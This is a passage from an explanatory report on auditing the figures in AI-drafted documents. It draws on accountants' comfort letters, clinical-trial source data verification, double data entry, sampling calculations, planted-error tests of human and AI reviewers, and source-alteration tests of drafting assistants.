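When a company sells shares or bonds to the public, the investment banks that handle the sale can be liable for serious errors in the prospectus, the document that describes the offer. They have a defense if they reasonably investigated the prospectus, so they usually ask the company's accountants for a *comfort letter*. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, sets the rules for these letters in *AS 6101*.

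Pinedo and Castillo (2023), in *Top 10 Practice Tips*, describe how it works. The banks' lawyers circle numbers in the prospectus. The accountants trace each circled number as far back as they can and put a symbol next to it. From strongest to weakest, the symbols mean that the accountants compared the number with, or recalculated it from:

1. the audited financial statements
2. interim statements, which get a less thorough review
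3. the company's accounting records
4. a schedule that the company prepared from those records

A fifth and weakest symbol means that they checked only the arithmetic.

If the table in the running example came from audited statements, the revenue of $412.6 million and the growth rate of 8.6% could get the strongest symbol. The 94% retention rate would probably get none, because accountants generally comment only on numbers from records that the company's financial controls cover. That usually excludes headcounts, market statistics and forecasts. For a number without a symbol, the lawyers can ask for supporting documents or a certificate from the company's chief financial officer. If neither supports the number, they can remove it.

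An AI drafting system could use similar levels. The "verified" mark in Proof-Carrying Numbers looks the same whether the record came from audited accounts or somebody's spreadsheet. Pinedo and Castillo warn that a company's own schedule may provide no support if the accountants can't vouch for the sources behind it.

Under the PCAOB standard for these letters, accountants report that two items agree, but can't say that the information "presents fairly" the company's position. They must also warn that their procedures might not reveal serious errors or omissions. Only the bank can decide whether the checks are sufficient for its purposes.

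Accountants could apply the same procedure to a prospectus that an AI assistant drafted, because whether a number gets a symbol depends on the records behind it. But Pinedo and Castillo don't report what the work costs or how many errors it finds, so their guide can't show whether the procedure would be worthwhile for ordinary drafts.

### Full and partial checking in clinical trials

Clinical trials provide much more evidence about costs and results. Hospital staff copy data from patients' medical records into the trial's forms, and in *source data verification* another person compares the forms with the records. Drug companies traditionally had most of the entries checked. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* (Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that this checking accounts for 25–40% of a trial's costs.

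Source data verification changes little of the data. Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials*, analyzed 1,168 trials and found that staff corrected only 3.7% of entries for any reason. In the median trial, verification led to corrections in 1.1% of entries. All ten authors worked either for drug companies, which pay for these checks, or for Medidata, the software company that supplied the data. They therefore had an interest in finding that companies could do less checking.

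But independent evidence supports the same conclusion. *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* compares checked and unchecked data for 533 patients. According to Sheetz and colleagues' summary, most of the errors were random copying mistakes, and correcting them didn't affect the trial's main conclusions. Even a complete check missed four patients who should not have been in the trial.

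A COVID-19 trial later provided a natural experiment. The researchers had relied on daily checklists and central monitoring instead of source data verification, but one funder required them to check 30% of the patients afterwards. Abbasi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification*, report the results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Entries checked | 340,532 |
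| Entries changed | 1,234 (0.36%) |
| Patients whose day of recovery changed | 9 |
| Harmful events added | 2 |
| Staff time | 61,073 hours |
| Cost | $6.1 million |

That is about 50 hours and $4,900 per changed entry, and none of the changes altered the trial's conclusions. Abbasi and colleagues were evaluating a strategy that some of them had helped design, and there were probably fewer errors to find than usual because the data had been collected carefully.

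The time required is also unusually high, at about six hours per form. In *Evaluation of source data verification in a multicentre cancer trial (PROTECT)*, Lane, Davis and colleagues (2013) measured 51 minutes per patient, or about 13 minutes per form. The six-hour figure presumably includes a lot of work besides comparing entries.

A low correction rate could mean that the data were good or that the checkers missed many errors. Hamidi and colleagues reviewed 28 articles and found that none measured the share of all errors that source data verification catches. They warn against cutting back on verification without knowing what it misses.

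Regulators have moved toward checking in proportion to risk. ICH, an international body that sets standards for drug trials, allows sponsors to check samples of their data under its current guideline, E6(R3). ICH still expects them to verify the data they have identified as more critical, and suggests adjusting the sample if earlier checks found problems. The US Food and Drug Administration released its final version of the guideline in September 2025, according to *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked* (Galio, 2026).

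This evidence applies only partly to AI drafts, because random errors do less harm in a trial. If a few of 1,000 blood pressure readings are slightly wrong, the errors mostly cancel out in the average. Readers of a financial summary use each figure separately, so 199 correct figures don't make up for a wrong operating margin. The trials support sampling the minor figures in a draft, but someone should still check every figure that a decision depends on.

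### Entering the data twice

How people check also matters. In *double entry*, they type the same data twice, software lists the differences, and someone resolves them using the original. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, had 195 undergraduates enter 30 data sheets using double entry, single entry checked by eye, or single entry with no check. Students who checked by eye made about 31 times as many errors as those who used double entry, and did not do significantly better than those who didn't check.

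The advantage seems to be smaller in real research. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, combined results from studies published between 1978 and 2008:

| Method | Entries with errors |
|---|---|
| Copying data out of medical records | 6.57% |
| Typing data once | 0.29% |
| Typing data twice | 0.14% |

The comparison is rough because the studies used different data and counted errors differently. Still, the first row suggests that people make far more mistakes when they find and interpret a value than when they only type it. Reviewing a draft is more like finding and interpreting values.

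Double entry can also fail when people resolve differences between the two entries. Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, planted errors in 20 data sheets and had 412 undergraduates look for them. Double entry was the most accurate method, but slower than the alternatives. Its users made mistakes when they matched the two entries to each other instead of to the original, sometimes adding new errors. The researchers suggest having a different person resolve the differences.

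For an AI draft, the equivalent is the blind check suggested earlier. A reviewer would look up the 2025 operating margin without seeing the draft's figure. Software would then compare the two figures, and a second person would settle any conflict by going back to the table. This keeps a bad link from leading the reviewer to the wrong cell.

A second AI model could do the blind reading more cheaply, but it might repeat the first model's mistake. On FAITH, two models both left out the shopping center's mortgage. Two people can also misread the same source. In the medical data extraction trial described earlier, two people extracting data independently were no more accurate than one person extracting it and the other checking the work.

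### A draft with 200 figures

Suppose an assistant writes a report with 200 figures, of which 10 are wrong. Nobody knows this yet. The auditor first runs a checker like the one that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built, which looks for a source entry with a matching value and label. Assume that it certifies 35% of the correct figures and 13% of the wrong ones:

- Correct figures certified: 190 × 0.35 ≈ 67
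- Wrong figures certified: 10 × 0.13 ≈ 1
- Figures left for people: about 132, of which about 9 are wrong

The checker saves people about a third of the work. But if it judges each figure independently, there is a 75% chance that it certifies at least one of the ten wrong figures. The auditor should therefore have a person check the headline figures even if the checker has certified them.

These rates come from a single benchmark of AI-written research papers. The 13% is 7 of 53 unsupported figures. The sample deliberately included extra certified figures, so this rate is probably somewhat too high. The checker could do much better or worse on financial or medical documents, and it ignores whole numbers.

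A cheaper option is to skip the checker and have a person look at 30 figures chosen at random. This misses all ten errors if they are all among the 170 figures that nobody checks. The probability is

170/200 × 169/199 × … × 161/191 ≈ 0.19

so there is a 19% chance of finding nothing wrong. Choosing the 30 from the figures that the checker didn't certify lowers this to about 9%. The table compares the options, assuming that people notice every wrong figure they check.

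| Method | Figures that people check | Wrong figures found, on average | Wrong figures left, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every figure | 200 | 10 | 0 |
| Run the checker, then check the rest | 132 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| Run the checker, then check 30 of the rest | 30 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Check 30 figures at random | 30 | 1.5 | 8.5 |

With either sample, most of the errors stay in the draft, so a sample can help decide whether a full check is needed but can't replace one. Finding even one error is a good reason to check every figure, starting with those nearby, because errors tend to cluster.

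Finding no errors in a random check is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. A draft with 17 wrong figures would pass a random check of 30 figures about 6% of the time. An auditor would have to check 51 figures to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error in a draft with ten.

### How many errors did the reviewers miss?

In practice, people don't notice every wrong figure. An auditor can estimate how many they miss by planting errors in a copy of the draft and keeping a list of them. Suppose the auditor plants 20 errors, and reviewers who check the whole draft find 14 of them along with 7 real ones. They caught 70% of the planted errors, so if they also caught 70% of the real ones, the original draft contained

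7 ÷ (14 / 20) = 10

real errors, and three are still in it.

The estimate depends on real errors being as easy to find as planted ones. If the auditor planted mostly swapped digits, but the assistant mostly takes values from the wrong year, the reviewers may have caught far fewer than 70% of the real errors. Calculating the estimate separately for each type of error helps:

| Type of error | Planted | Planted errors caught | Real errors found | Estimated real errors |
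|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits or scale | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Value from the wrong year or row | 10 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 20 | 14 | 7 | 13.1 |

The reviewers found the same number of errors as before, but the estimate is now about 13 instead of 10. If they had caught none of the planted errors of some type, nobody could estimate how many real errors of that type they had missed.

With only 20 planted errors, the reviewers' true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. That uncertainty alone gives a range of about 8 to 15 real errors in the simple calculation. Planting 20 errors in one draft also makes mistakes unusually common, which may make reviewers more alert. Planting one or two errors in each of many drafts and combining the results is better. Someone then has to remove every planted error before each draft goes out.

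### Planted errors and AI reviewers

Auditors can also plant errors to test AI reviewers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, along with two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

Most of the benefit of combining systems came from using different models, since running the same model three times found no additional errors. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. An AI reviewer is therefore a poor safeguard against a summary that leaves out the fall in operating margin.

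The errors were of many kinds, including flaws in research design, so 71% isn't a catch rate for wrong figures. Litvak also didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked whether those that didn't match a planted error were valid. Combining systems would give a person even more comments to sort through. The tests took place between March and June, and newer models may do better.

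Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, designed a test that is easier to adapt to numbers. They planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and scored numerical errors separately from errors in mathematics, citations and general content. Each type came in subtle, clear and blatant versions. The AI reviewers also read unaltered copies so the researchers could count false alarms.

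On the astrophysics papers, Claude Code, an AI agent that could run its own calculations, caught 91.1% of the numerical errors when it had detailed instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 57.8% with similar instructions but 13.3% when the prompt asked only for a referee's report. An auditor should therefore test the model with the exact prompt and tools that reviewers will use.

The numerical errors were mostly contradictions within a paper, such as a different value in the abstract and the main text. The citation errors are more relevant to tracing figures, because some were misquoted values from other papers. On the astrophysics papers, the system that had to open the cited papers caught 46.7% of the citation errors, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. It had no such advantage on the machine learning papers, apparently because the models' training data covered that literature better.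 A company's unpublished results are unlikely to be in that data, so a reviewer of a financial draft needs the source.

Asking a model to verify a document helps, but it may still miss most errors. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 manuscripts and tested two older open models. The models caught 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when also told to cross-check the manuscript. Alharbi first confirmed that a reviewer could detect each error from the manuscript. Auditors should do the same with their own planted errors, or they may blame a reviewer for missing an error that couldn't be detected from the source.

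### Changing the source to test an assistant

An auditor can test an assistant by giving it two versions of a source that differ in one value and comparing the drafts. If the figure changes to match, the assistant followed the source. ClashEval used altered documents similarly, but it tested short answers to questions. An audit should use the assistant's normal instructions and ask for a complete draft, because a model that answers a direct question correctly can still put the wrong figure in a paragraph.

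Each kind of error needs its own test. Here are some for the running example:

| Error to test for | Change to the source or request | Correct figure | Sign of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | Change 2025 revenue to $396.4 million | $396.4 million | $394.6 million |
| Value learned in training | Change 2025 revenue to $396.4 million | $396.4 million | $412.6 million |
| Wrong year | Swap the two columns along with their headings | 2025 margin of 11.8% | 2025 margin of 12.4% |
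| Wrong scale | Put "in thousands of dollars" above the table and 412,600 in the cell | $412.6 million | $412.6 billion |
| Wrong formula | Change 2025 revenue to $396.4 million | Growth of 4.3% | Growth of 4.1% |
| Invented figure | Ask for the customer retention rate | "Not in the source" | Any percentage |

One change can test for several errors at once. If the auditor changes 2025 revenue to $396.4 million, reported growth of 4.1% means that the assistant divided by the wrong year's revenue, and 8.6% means that it probably reused the original growth rate.

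The changed value should be plausible, since models are more likely to reject a value far from the one they learned. The auditor also has to change every copy of the value, including any in the text around the table, or the source will contradict itself and there will be no single correct answer. The test for learned values works only if the original value was public before the model's training ended, which rules out invented companies and results released last week.

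The words around the number need checking too. If the auditor changes the 2025 margin to 13.1%, a draft could report the new value correctly but still describe it as a fall from 12.4%. An assistant should pass if it reports the changed value and notes that it differs from the published accounts, because it has told the reader what the source contains.

The auditor should report a separate error rate for each type of test, with the number of tests. If an assistant makes no errors in 300 independent tests of one type, the auditor can be 95% confident that its error rate for that type is below about 1%. With 12 errors in 300, the estimate is 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 7%. Figures in the same draft aren't independent, so testing one figure in each of 300 drafts is much more informative than testing 30 figures in each of 10 drafts.

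The test sources should resemble the documents the assistant will use at work, including long tables, footnotes and unclear labels, because an assistant that does well on tidy sources might still make mistakes with messier ones. The developer should also repeat the tests after changing the model, the instructions or the source format, since any of these changes could affect the error rates.
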